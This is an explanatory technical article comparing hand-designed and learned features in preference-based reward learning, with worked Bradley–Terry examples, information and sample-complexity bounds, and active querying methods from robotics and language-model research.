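# Hand-crafted and learned features for inferring preferences, and how much data each needs

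## What is preference inference, and what part do features play in it?

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from their choices. The evidence may be a comparison between two options, a ranking of several, or a demonstration of how the person would carry out a task. A learner uses this evidence to estimate a reward function (economists call it a utility function), which scores every option by how much the person wants it. Robotics researchers use preference inference to adapt a machine to its user, and developers of language models use it to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. The reward is usually calculated from features, which are measured properties of an option, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. A designer can write the features down in advance or a neural network can learn them, and that choice largely determines how much data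 the learner needs from people.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) describes a household robot that carries a cup near a laptop. The robot's owner wants it to keep the cup away from the laptop in case of a spill. She can demonstrate the movement, or push the robot's arm aside while it moves, which roboticists call a correction. She could also watch two movements and say which she prefers. Each recorded choice is one preference label.

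Comparisons can be easier to give than demonstrations or ratings. People often struggle to steer a robot arm with many joints through the movement they want, or to put a number on how good a movement was. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people only which of two trajectories they preferred. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions, such as a car's path over a few seconds. Demonstrations can also mislead, because people do not always want a car to drive the way they do.

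A good estimate of the reward predicts what a person would choose between options they haven't yet been shown. It also guides a robot's behaviour, since the robot can search for the movement with the highest reward and perform it. Guiding behaviour is harder because the search tends to turn up options whose estimated reward is too high by mistake, often ones that the labels barely covered. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that for any number of labels above one, there are cases in which a system that simply maximises the best-fitting reward does clearly worse than the best available behaviour.

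### The linear reward and the Bradley–Terry model

Write x for an option and φ(x) for the list of its k feature values. The simplest reward in common use is a weighted sum of them:

r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Each weight expresses how much the person cares about one feature, and a negative weight means the person wants less of that feature. Once the features are fixed, only the k weights are left to infer. The reward is linear in the features, but a feature can itself be a complicated function of the option, such as the square of a distance or a yes-or-no test for a collision.

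A second assumption connects rewards to choices. People are inconsistent, so most methods treat an answer as a matter of probability. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the two options have equal rewards, the person picks each one half the time. If A's reward is 1 unit higher, the person picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is 3 units higher, about 95%.

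Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Doubling all the weights leaves the order of the options unchanged, so if people never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only the proportions between the weights. For this reason, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) restricts w to a length of at most 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, scaling up all the weights widens every gap in reward and so describes a person who answers more consistently.

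The same exponential rule extends to other kinds of evidence. When a person picks from several options, the denominator sums over all of them. For a full ranking, the rule applies first to the top choice and then repeatedly to the options that remain (the Plackett–Luce model). A demonstration can be treated as a choice from every trajectory the person could have produced. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is based on this idea, where "inverse reinforcement learning" means inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. The denominator is then hard to compute because it covers an enormous or continuous set of trajectories, so the learner can usually only approximate it.

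Linearity also lets feature totals summarize a demonstration, because the expected total reward of a way of behaving equals w times its expected feature totals. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this fact to build the algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a system matches an expert's feature totals, it earns what the expert earns, whatever the expert's weights are. The system can therefore drive about as well as the expert even if its estimate of the weights is wrong. That is enough for imitation on the same task, but not for learning what the expert values or using the reward somewhere else.

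### One comparison worked by hand

In a standard small example, Bıyık and Sadigh use a driving simulator and describe a car's trajectory by four features: keeping to the lane, speed, a straight heading and avoiding collisions with other vehicles. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more of that quality. In trajectory A, the car stays behind a slow vehicle. In trajectory B, it overtakes, going faster but leaving its lane and coming close to the other vehicle. The learner's current guess is that this person cares about speed three times as much as about any other feature.

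| Feature | A (stay behind) | B (overtake) | A − B | Weight before the label | Weight after the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Speed | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 3 | 2.77 |
| Heading | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.23 |

With the weights before the label, the rewards are

r(A) = 1(0.9) + 3(0.5) + 1(1.0) + 1(0.9) = 4.3

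r(B) = 1(0.6) + 3(0.9) + 1(0.8) + 1(0.5) = 4.6

The difference r(A) − r(B) is −0.3, so the model gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0.3)), or about 43%. The probability that the person chooses B, the overtaking car, is therefore about 57%.

The person chooses A. To make that answer more probable, the learner moves the weights along the gradient of log P(A over B) with respect to w, which is (1 − P)(φ(A) − φ(B)). Here 1 − P is 0.57, so one step of size 1 adds 0.57 times the "A − B" column to the weights. The weight on speed falls because A was the slower option, and the other three weights rise. The model's probability for A goes up from 43% to 49%. If the person had chosen B, every weight would have moved the opposite way, with a factor of 0.43 instead of 0.57, because the weights move less when the answer is more expected.

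Bıyık and Sadigh do this in a Bayesian way, keeping a whole distribution over possible weights and multiplying it by the probability of each answer. The geometry is easiest to see for a person who never errs. Choosing A then implies

0.3w₁ − 0.4w₂ + 0.2w₃ + 0.4w₄ > 0

which cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. The starting guess (1, 3, 1, 1) gives −0.3 and lies on the wrong side. Each further comparison makes another cut, and which comparisons the learner asks about matters a good deal. If A and B had shared the same heading, the label would have left the heading weight exactly where it was. Sadigh and colleagues therefore had the system construct each question so that either answer would remove as much as possible of the remaining space.

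The arithmetic also shows how much the result depends on the list of features. If the person actually chose A because hard acceleration makes them carsick, the update would still raise the weights on lane keeping, heading and collision avoidance. None of the four features measures acceleration, and the update can only adjust the weights on features the designer supplied.

### Who or what supplies the features

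A designer can specify the features by hand. Alongside driving, Bıyık and Sadigh used simulated tasks in which a lunar lander has six features (including final vertical speed, path length and distance from the landing pad) and a small car on a hill has three. Some designed features encode a lot of expert knowledge. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) mentions a table-tennis system with a feature for the distance between the ball and the opponent's elbow.

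Features can also be learned from the preference labels. A neural network receives a raw description of each option, such as the positions of all a robot's joints, and has to learn from the labels both what to measure and how much each measurement matters. The third possibility is pretraining, in which the network learns first from other, more plentiful data, such as ordinary text, and then from the preference labels.

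It is tempting to describe all this as a contest between linear rewards and deep ones, but the mathematics does not divide that way. A deep network passes its input through a series of layers, and in a typical reward network the last layer multiplies the values it receives by a set of weights and adds them up. So the network computes

r(x) = w·φ_θ(x)

where θ stands for all the parameters of the earlier layers. This is a linear reward again, on features that the earlier layers compute. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same connection from the other end, and point out that the older linear method is a network with a single linear output joined directly to its inputs. What differs is where φ comes from. If a designer wrote it, a label adjusts only w. If the network has to learn it, the same label adjusts w and θ together.

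In language models, features can come from more than one source. Zhu and colleagues obtain φ by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model. Their analysis then holds φ fixed, so the preference labels fit only the new final weights. They note that reward training for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human rankings in 2022, could keep adjusting φ. Its features therefore came first from text and then partly from preference labels. Designed and learned features can also be combined in one weighted sum, as in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021).

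Another approach feeds features that a designer has already chosen into a network. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on a grid map dotted with coloured objects, where the features were the distances to the nearest object of each colour. A cell was worth entering only if it lay within 3 steps of the first colour and within 2 of the second. The network learned this rule, but the linear method did not, because no weighted sum of the distances can express that both conditions must hold. A designer could have got the same result by adding a feature for the combination. However, neither the network nor any other function of the distances could recover information that the distances leave out. Bobu and colleagues make the general point that the chosen features limit which rewards a learner can represent, however flexible the function applied to them.

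The field began with features chosen by a designer. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng assumed that an expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) kept the weighted sum and added a probabilistic account of behaviour. Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced deep networks in 2015, mostly using given features but with one experiment on the raw grid. In 2016, Finn and colleagues trained networks directly on the state of a real robot arm, without hand-written features, for tasks that included placing a dish in a rack. A current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still uses the linear form, presenting maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a search for the weight vector w.

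The textbook also warns, as the early papers did, that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A short list of features rules out most of them before any data arrive. Without the list, something else has to rule them out. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off in learning from demonstrations, between methods that require a rigid structure, such as linearity in predefined features, and less structured ones that need far more data.

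### Three costs behind "how much data"

Claims about data requirements are easy to misread because "data" can refer to several burdens. The most visible is preference labels, which take people's time and attention. Bıyık and Sadigh asked each of ten people for 150 comparisons. The number of comparisons does not measure the whole burden, because people also wait while the system computes what to ask. In the driving simulator, computing the single most useful question took 79 seconds on average. Choosing questions ten at a time cut this to between 5 and 6 seconds, but the learner generally needed more questions.

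Unlabelled data is a separate cost. It consists of text, images or recorded movements that nobody has labelled with preferences. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a network could learn its features from such data and use demonstrations only to refine them. Collecting the data and training on it still takes money and computing power, but nobody has to answer questions.

The designer's time is the easiest of the three to overlook because it seldom appears in a results table. Bobu and colleagues describe writing a good feature as slow trial and error, especially when the feature has to capture a complex aspect of the task. Finn and colleagues add that for some tasks an expert's intuition is not good enough to produce suitable features. When one study fits four designed features with a hundred labels and another trains a network on many thousands, the label counts don't include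 the work of choosing the four features.

A designer writes a feature list once, and a company pretrains a network once, and both can then serve any number of people with the same kind of task. Labels about personal taste, however, have to be collected for every new user. A method that reduces the number of labels but requires extensive design or pretraining may therefore be worthwhile for a product with a million users but not for a single experiment.

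## Why can a short list of hand-designed features be fitted with few labels?

Each comparison carries a limited amount of information. If a designer has already chosen the features, all of that information goes towards estimating the weights, and a list of four features has only four weights. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, as long as the comparisons vary every feature on the list.

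### What one comparison reveals about the weights

The list of feature differences between two options is Δφ = φ(A) − φ(B), the "A − B" column in the driving example. As that example showed, an error-free answer cuts weight space in two along the flat surface w·Δφ = 0, which passes through the origin (a line for two weights, a plane for three). Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that Δφ summarizes everything the question can reveal. Two pairs of trajectories that look quite different on screen amount to the same question about the weights if their feature differences match.

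Real people do err, so an answer makes one side of the surface more probable without ruling out the other. Fisher information measures how tightly such an answer pins down the weights. Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that the person picks A, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·Δφ)), and let y equal 1 if they pick A and 0 if they pick B. The log-probability of the answer is

ℓ(w) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

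The gradient of ℓ with respect to w is (y − p)Δφ, which is the same update that moved the weights in the driving example. Differentiating once more gives −p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ. The answer y has dropped out, so the curvature is the same whichever option the person picks. Fisher information is the expected curvature with its sign reversed:

I(w) = p(1 − p) ΔφΔφᵀ

Here Δφ is a column of k numbers and Δφᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. Their product is a k-by-k table whose entry in row i and column j is ΔφᵢΔφⱼ. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It peaks at 0.25 when the person is equally likely to pick either option, and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9 and to about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so an answer that the learner could have predicted adds little information.

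In the driving example, p was 0.43 and the feature differences were 0.3, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the other three weights were already known, the comparison would provide 0.24 × 0.3², or about 0.02 units of information, on the lane-keeping weight, and about 0.04 on the speed weight. But the other weights are unknown, and changes in different weights can cancel out. For example, raising the lane-keeping weight by 4 and the speed weight by 3 leaves w·Δφ unchanged, because 0.3 × 4 = 0.4 × 3. One comparison provides information about only one direction in weight space, so learning about all k weights takes at least k comparisons with linearly independent Δφ.

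### Four features and four hundred

Information from separate answers adds up. Suppose the two options in each comparison differ by one unit in one feature and match in all the others, and p stays near 1/2. Each comparison then adds 0.25 to the information about that feature's weight and nothing to the information about the other weights. With many labels per weight, the standard error of a fitted weight (the typical size of its error) is about 1 divided by the square root of its information.

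| Features | Comparisons | Comparisons per weight | Information per weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 400 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 100 | 25 | 0.2 |

A standard error of 0.2 is small enough to be useful. If the true weight on a feature is 1, a person picks the option with one more unit of that feature 73% of the time. An estimate of 0.8 would predict 69%, and an estimate of 1.2 would predict 77%. With a standard error of 2, the estimate could easily be −1 or 3, which predict 27% and 95%, so the data may not even show whether the person likes or dislikes the feature.

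The middle row makes the long list look better than it is. With only one answer about a weight, the best-fitting weight is infinite, because a larger weight always makes the observed choice more probable. The learner needs a limit or a prior to get a sensible estimate, and the standard error of 2 is only a rough guide to how little the label contributed.

In general, this design gives a standard error of 2√(k/n) for k features and n comparisons. Changing many features at once doesn't avoid the problem, because each label then depends on all the weights only through a single sum. If Δφ has length 1 and is spread evenly over k features, each feature changes by 1/√k, and each weight again gets 1/k of the information. Larger changes provide more information, until the gap in reward is so wide that the answers are predictable.

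### The d/n bound and the directions it covers

Zhu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for comparisons of any design. They write d for the number of features and assume that the learner knows the features and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. In its simplest form, their bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

where w* is the true list of weights and ŵ is the list that best fits the n comparisons. C is a fixed constant, and γ is a lower limit on p(1 − p), set by how large the weights and features can be. Apart from the logarithm, the error shrinks as the square root of d/n. Twice as many features therefore call for about twice as many labels, and halving the error takes four times as many. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison: moving from 95% to 99.9% has the same effect as adding about four features.

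The bound is more useful for describing how the number of labels needed grows than for predicting that number for a particular project. Zhu and colleagues do not give a value for C, and γ reflects the most one-sided question possible, so a few lopsided comparisons can make the bound far too cautious. They also proved that, among problems with similar coverage, no method that uses the labels to choose options can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than the square root of d/n.

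The subscript Σ matters as much as the rate. It stands for the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over the comparisons in the data, and the norm of an error v is √(vᵀΣv). Multiplying this out gives

‖v‖²_Σ = (1/n) [(v·Δφ₁)² + (v·Δφ₂)² + … + (v·Δφₙ)²]

If v is the error in the weights, v·Δφᵢ is the error in the predicted reward difference for the i-th comparison. The norm is therefore the typical error in reward differences over the pairs the person has already compared. When each comparison changes one feature by one unit, and each feature changes equally often, the norm equals the typical error in the weights, and the bound scales like 2√(k/n).

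An error that never affects a compared pair adds nothing to the norm, however large it is. If both cars in every comparison had the same heading, the heading weight could be wrong by 100 and the bound would still hold. The same problem arises when features always change together. If the faster car always came closer to the other vehicle by a matching amount, the answers would show how the person values speed and danger together, but not separately.

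Correlations between features can make their weights harder to learn even when the list is short. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) represent what an agent cares about as a weighted sum of a few named values. In one simulated test, agents choose routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's, and they note that correlations between the values make the agent's weights harder to learn.

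When options share a short list of features, the learner can use a label about one pair to judge other pairs that nobody has compared, as long as they differ in the same features. If every option instead has its own feature, the learner must find a separate weight for each option. Zhu and colleagues observe that the comparisons must then link all the options into one connected network. If people only compare apples with pears and buses with trains, the learner cannot tell from the labels whether anyone prefers a pear to a bus.

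### Why maximising the fitted reward can still fail

The d/n bound doesn't protect a robot that simply maximises the fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier, uses four options and true weights of −1 on feature 1 and 0.1 on feature 2. (Their example also has a third feature, which is zero for every option.)

| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
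| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Option 4 is the best. All but one of the n comparisons are between options 1 and 2, which differ only in feature 2, so the learner estimates the weight on feature 2 very well. The remaining comparison is between options 2 and 3, which differ only in feature 1. The person prefers option 3 by one unit of reward, but under the Bradley–Terry model they still have a 27% chance of picking option 2. If they do, the fitted weight on feature 1 is positive, and the robot chooses option 1 or 2 and loses at least one unit of reward compared with option 4.

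More comparisons between options 1 and 2 cannot correct this mistake, because they contain no information about feature 1. The mistake also adds little to the norm, because feature 1 varied in only one of the n comparisons. The fitted reward would still predict answers to the usual question very well.

Zhu and colleagues address this with a pessimistic learner, which keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the labels and finds the lowest reward that any of them gives to each way of behaving. It then picks the behaviour whose lowest reward is highest. In the example, options 1 and 2 both depend on the poorly measured weight, so their lowest rewards are very low and the robot avoids them. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Pessimism works here because nearly every comparison measured option 4's only non-zero feature, so the data cover that option well. If the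 data covered the best option poorly, a pessimistic learner might avoid it too.

### Choosing the questions

A learner that can choose its own questions can fix poor coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair of options whose feature difference is least covered by earlier comparisons. In the four-option example, that would mean asking about feature 1. Roboticists had already developed a Bayesian version of this idea, called active querying. After each update to its distribution over w, the learner searches for the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most.

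The method depends on how the learner scores possible questions. Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal, the rule described earlier, which measures each region of weight space by its probability. They proved a limit on the number of rounds needed to converge. In driving simulations, their method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose questions actively.

However, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified a flaw in volume removal. Showing the person two identical options achieves the best possible score. Whatever the person's weights are, they pick each option with probability 1/2, so the update halves the probability of every w. This removes half the volume, but rescaling the distribution to add up to 1 restores the original distribution. The researchers argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually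 gets stuck on some other question before finding this one.

Less extreme versions of the flaw also cause trouble. If a robot thinks any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to suit its user, volume removal can lead it to ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but she can't tell the two movements apart. Bıyık and colleagues therefore score questions by information gain:

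information gain = (learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty, averaged over the plausible w)

Both uncertainties are entropies, measured in bits. For identical options, the learner is completely unsure of the answer (1 bit) and so is the person (1 bit), so the gain is zero. In a better question, half of the plausible weights make A the obvious choice and the other half make B obvious. The learner still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but the person has almost none, so the gain is close to 1 bit. The Fisher formula also gives identical options a value of zero, because Δφ is zero even though p is 1/2.

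Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so the learner picks the best next question each time. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, with a finite pool of questions and no sampling error, a learner choosing this way gains at least 95% of the information in the best sequence if it asks about three times as many questions. They also showed that the learner should stop when every remaining question's cost exceeds its expected information.

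### How many questions people answered

In the user study for *Asking Easy Questions*, each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks (driving, and tossing an object into baskets), and twelve worked with a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier. In both simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour based on the weights learned from those questions.

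That is good evidence that one way of choosing questions is better than another, but it doesn't show that 15 answers are enough to measure someone's weights accurately. The researchers had also asked participants to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, which probably helped the linear model fit.

Other driving studies collected more answers per person. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, 15 licensed drivers each answered 100 actively chosen questions, plus 75 for testing. Bıyık and Sadigh, as mentioned earlier, used 150 comparisons per person. Studies with designed features have typically collected between a dozen and 150 answers from each person.

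Counting bits shows why numbers this low are plausible. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and placing a weight in one of ten bands takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Four weights therefore need at least 14 questions and 400 weights need at least 1,329, even if the person never errs and every question splits the remaining possibilities in half. Noise in real answers raises both figures. Because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25 for any question, halving the error of a rough estimate still takes about four times as many labels. Active querying avoids wasted questions, but the number needed still grows with the number of weights.

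### Why a short list also keeps the computation manageable

To score a question, the learner has to average over all plausible weights. With ten possible values per weight, a full grid has 10,000 points for four features and 10⁴⁰⁰ for 400. Bıyık and colleagues avoid the grid by drawing random samples from the distribution. In their simulations, they used a hundred sampled weight lists and searched a pool of 500,000 ready-made questions. A hundred samples can represent uncertainty about four weights fairly well. In a space of 400 weights, they span at most a hundred directions, so the learner could not measure its uncertainty in at least 300 others.

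Even with a short list of features, waiting for questions can annoy people. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) called learning from comparisons alone very inefficient and combined it with demonstrations. According to Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, participants in that study still complained about the speed. Preparing questions in batches shortens the wait, but the ten highest-scoring questions tend to be near-copies of one another. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh therefore select each batch with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of dissimilar items, adjusted to favour informative questions as well. Several people with similar preferences can then answer different questions from the batch at the same time.

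Choosing the most informative question may produce a strange one. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* reports that using information gain in the driving simulator led to a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into another vehicle and a car that left the road and reversed. The paper instead uses a method that takes two plausible but clearly different sets of weights and shows the best trajectory for each.

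### What the designer has already settled

The four driving features in that study were also written so that a higher value was always meant to be better, which ruled out negative weights. This leaves one-sixteenth of all directions in weight space, the same reduction as four perfectly chosen, error-free answers would give. The speed feature is the negative squared distance from a target speed, and the collision feature is a bell-shaped penalty stretched to match the proportions of a car, so labels aren't needed to establish that crashing is bad or how quickly the danger fades with distance.

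These reductions in labels all assume that the list contains everything the person cares about. Zhu and colleagues' bound requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the known features, and active querying measures uncertainty only about the weights on those features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues likewise start from a set of values that someone has already identified as relevant. Standard errors shrink as labels accumulate, whether or not the list is complete, so a small standard error is not evidence that the list is complete.

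## Why does learning the features from the same labels take many more?

A network that learns its own features has to infer both the features and their weights from the preference labels, each of which provides at most one bit of information. The same labels therefore have to narrow down a much larger set of possible reward functions. Many of those functions give the same ranking for every pair the person has compared but different rankings for options she hasn't seen.

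### One label and thousands of unknowns

In a deep reward, w·φ_θ(x), each label adjusts both the weights w and the parameters θ behind the features. If a person prefers A to B, one gradient step gives

change in w ∝ (1 − P) [φ_θ(A) − φ_θ(B)]

change in θ ∝ (1 − P) ∇_θ [w·φ_θ(A) − w·φ_θ(B)]

The first line is the familiar update. The second contains w, so the current weights affect how the features change, and the new features then affect the next change in the weights. Early in training, the weights and the features are both little better than random.

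If g is the gradient of r(A) − r(B) with respect to w and θ together, the Fisher information in the label is p(1 − p)ggᵀ, so the label still gives information about only one direction in parameter space, however many parameters there are. A linear reward on 13 inputs has 13 parameters, while a small network on the same inputs, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, has about 10,000.

The parameter count overstates the difficulty, because many settings of a network's parameters give exactly the same reward. For example, doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged, so the learner needs no labels to choose between the two versions. It needs many labels to distinguish between rewards that match on the compared options but differ elsewhere.

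The owner of the robot that carries a cup near a laptop demonstrates the task once, guiding the arm in an arc around the laptop with the cup level. Her demonstration fits "avoid the laptop", "keep the cup upright" and "move in curves". If a designer has supplied features only for laptop distance and cup tilt, the learner ignores curvature. It only has to estimate how much she cares about each of the two features, and a few well-chosen comparisons will separate them.

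A network that receives the raw positions of the arm's joints has no such protection, so it could also fit the demonstration with a preference for keeping the elbow to the left of the shoulder. The owner can rule out a preference for curved paths by choosing a straight path when the table is empty, but that answer may not rule out the elbow explanation. More demonstrations with the laptop in the same place wouldn't help much, because they would all fit the same explanations.

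The number of possible explanations grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose we divide each input's range into five bands, and the reward can be high or low in each combination of bands. Two inputs give 25 combinations, four give 625, and 27 give about 7 × 10¹⁸. If knowing the reward in one combination revealed nothing about the others, the learner would need roughly one label for each. Real rewards usually vary smoothly, so a label for one option also helps predict the reward of similar options.

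### How slowly the guaranteed error shrinks

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how much smoothness helps. They studied a learner that fits a deep network to N comparisons and then, in each situation, picks the option with the highest estimated reward. Its loss is the true reward of the best option minus the true reward of the option it picks, averaged over situations. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in N, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most about

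[ d^β N^(−β/(d+2β)) + √(log(1/δ)/N) ]^(1/(3−2α))

Here d is the number of inputs to the reward function, such as joint coordinates, whereas in the linear bound it was the number of features the designer had supplied. The smoothness β is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the reward and still get bounded derivatives. If β is 2, the reward has bounded second derivatives, so its slope cannot change abruptly.

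The margin parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and describes how clear people's preferences are. Luo and colleagues assume that the probability of a person picking the best option over some alternative is within t of one half in at most a share c·t^(α/(1−α)) of situations, where c is a constant. At α = 0, this condition rules nothing out. At α = 0.5, the probability is below 60% in at most a share 0.1c of situations. At α = 0.9, that limit falls to 0.000000001c, so near-even choices almost never happen.

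The best case is α close to 1, where the outer exponent becomes 1 and the leading term shrinks as N^(−β/(d+2β)). The table compares this rate with the d/n bound for a linear reward.

| Reward | Leading term shrinks as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in known features | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Deep, d = 4, β = 2 | N^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| Deep, d = 27, β = 2 | N^(−2/31) | About 46,000 times as much |

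Twenty-seven inputs is not many for a robot, since the three coordinates of each of seven joints and two nearby objects already add up to 27. Adding features doesn't change the linear reward's factor of four, but adding inputs increases the number of labels the deep reward needs for each further improvement. Without a margin condition, the exponent is a third as large, so the two factors for the deep reward rise to 4,096 and about 10¹⁴.

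The network must be large enough to represent the true reward closely, but a larger network needs more comparisons to avoid fitting noise in the data. In Luo and colleagues' proof, the error from using too small a network falls as the network's size to the power −2β/d, where size is a product of width and depth factors. Halving this error takes a network twice as large with four inputs, but more than 100 times as large with 27.

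A smoother reward makes the rate much better. With 27 inputs and β = 10, halving the leading term would take only 26 times the data. However, the factor d^β in front would rise from 729 to about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the bound would start much higher.

These figures are worst-case upper bounds, and nobody has measured a need for 46,000 times as many labels. They hold for every reward function of the given smoothness, including ones that depend on all 27 inputs in complicated ways. The bounds may also be loose. In ordinary regression, where the learner sees noisy scores instead of choices, the best possible rate for squared error has twice the exponent. If learning from comparisons could match that rate, the factor for 27 inputs would fall from 46,000 to about 215.

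The rows of the table also measure slightly different things. The linear bound is on errors in reward differences, whereas the deep bound is on the loss from choosing badly. Luo and colleagues' step from reward error to loss applies however the reward is estimated, so under the same favourable margin, and with comparisons that cover every feature, a linear learner would need only twice the data to halve its loss. The exact ratios are uncertain, but the deep learner's disadvantage grows with the number of inputs under all of these versions.

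### Why real problems are often easier

Clear preferences help a great deal, as the role of α suggests. This is compatible with the earlier finding that predictable answers contain little information. An easy choice reveals little about the exact size of a gap in reward, but if the gap is wide, the learner doesn't need its exact size to pick the right option.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation with ten inputs and 16,384 training comparisons. For between 10% and 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the probability behind each answer with one between 40% and 60%, as if the person had almost no preference. As they altered more comparisons, the loss grew and varied more between runs. In a separate test, a wide range of network sizes did almost equally well, so a developer does not need to know β in advance to choose a workable network.

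Real data also tend to vary in far fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests. A robot arm's joints are attached to one another, so their coordinates cannot change independently, and sensible movements are a small part of what the arm could do. If both the options and the reward depend on only a few underlying quantities, the number of those quantities matters more than the number of inputs.

"Effective dimension" is one way to express this mathematically. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, used it to analyse a learner that repeatedly offers a person two options and uses a network to estimate the reward from the answers. The learner tries to lose as little reward as possible along the way. For a very wide network, the output is close to a linear function of a huge list of features, namely the gradients of the output with respect to the network's initial parameters.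 The effective dimension is

d̃ = log(1 + cs₁) + log(1 + cs₂) + log(1 + cs₃) + …

where sᵢ measures how much the available pairs of options differ along the i-th independent direction in that feature space. The constant c depends on how predictable the answers can be and on how strongly the learner keeps its parameters near their starting values.

Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters and the options differ a lot in four directions (cs = 100) but hardly at all in the rest (cs = 0.0001). The four directions contribute about 18.5 to the effective dimension and the other 9,996 add 1.0, for a total of 19.5. If cs were 100 in all 10,000 directions, the effective dimension would be about 46,000.

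In Verma and colleagues' bound, the total loss over T comparisons grows roughly as d̃√T, where d̃ is the effective dimension, so the average loss per comparison falls as d̃/√T. If d̃ stays fixed, halving the average loss takes four times as many labels, just as it does for a linear reward. But d̃ can grow as new options arrive, and the guarantee is useful only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. This bound is consistent with Luo and colleagues' bound, because a complicated set of options can have a very large effective dimension.

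This analysis may not carry over to networks whose features change substantially during training, because the proof requires a network so wide that its features barely move from their random starting values. The learner is then fitting weights to a long, fixed list of random features.

In Verma and colleagues' simulations with five inputs and rewards that depended on a square or a cosine, the network-based learners had smaller losses than the linear ones. Their losses grew as the researchers raised the number of inputs from 5 to 25.

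### Which comparisons connect the options

How much a label helps with other options depends on which pairs people compare. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify two quantities, margin and connectivity, that control how efficiently a learner uses comparisons. The margin is the difference in true reward between two options. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs represent the pairs the learner will later judge.

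To define connectivity, take two candidate reward functions f and g, and compare how much they disagree in two places:

connectivity = the minimum over f and g of (average squared disagreement about reward differences on compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test options)

The variance is taken within each situation, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. If two candidates agree on every pair in the data but rank the test options differently, connectivity is zero. The cup demonstration had this problem, because "avoid the laptop" and "move in curves" matched on everything the learner had seen. For a linear reward, connectivity depends only on how well the data cover the least covered direction in feature space, which was also the problem in the four-option example.

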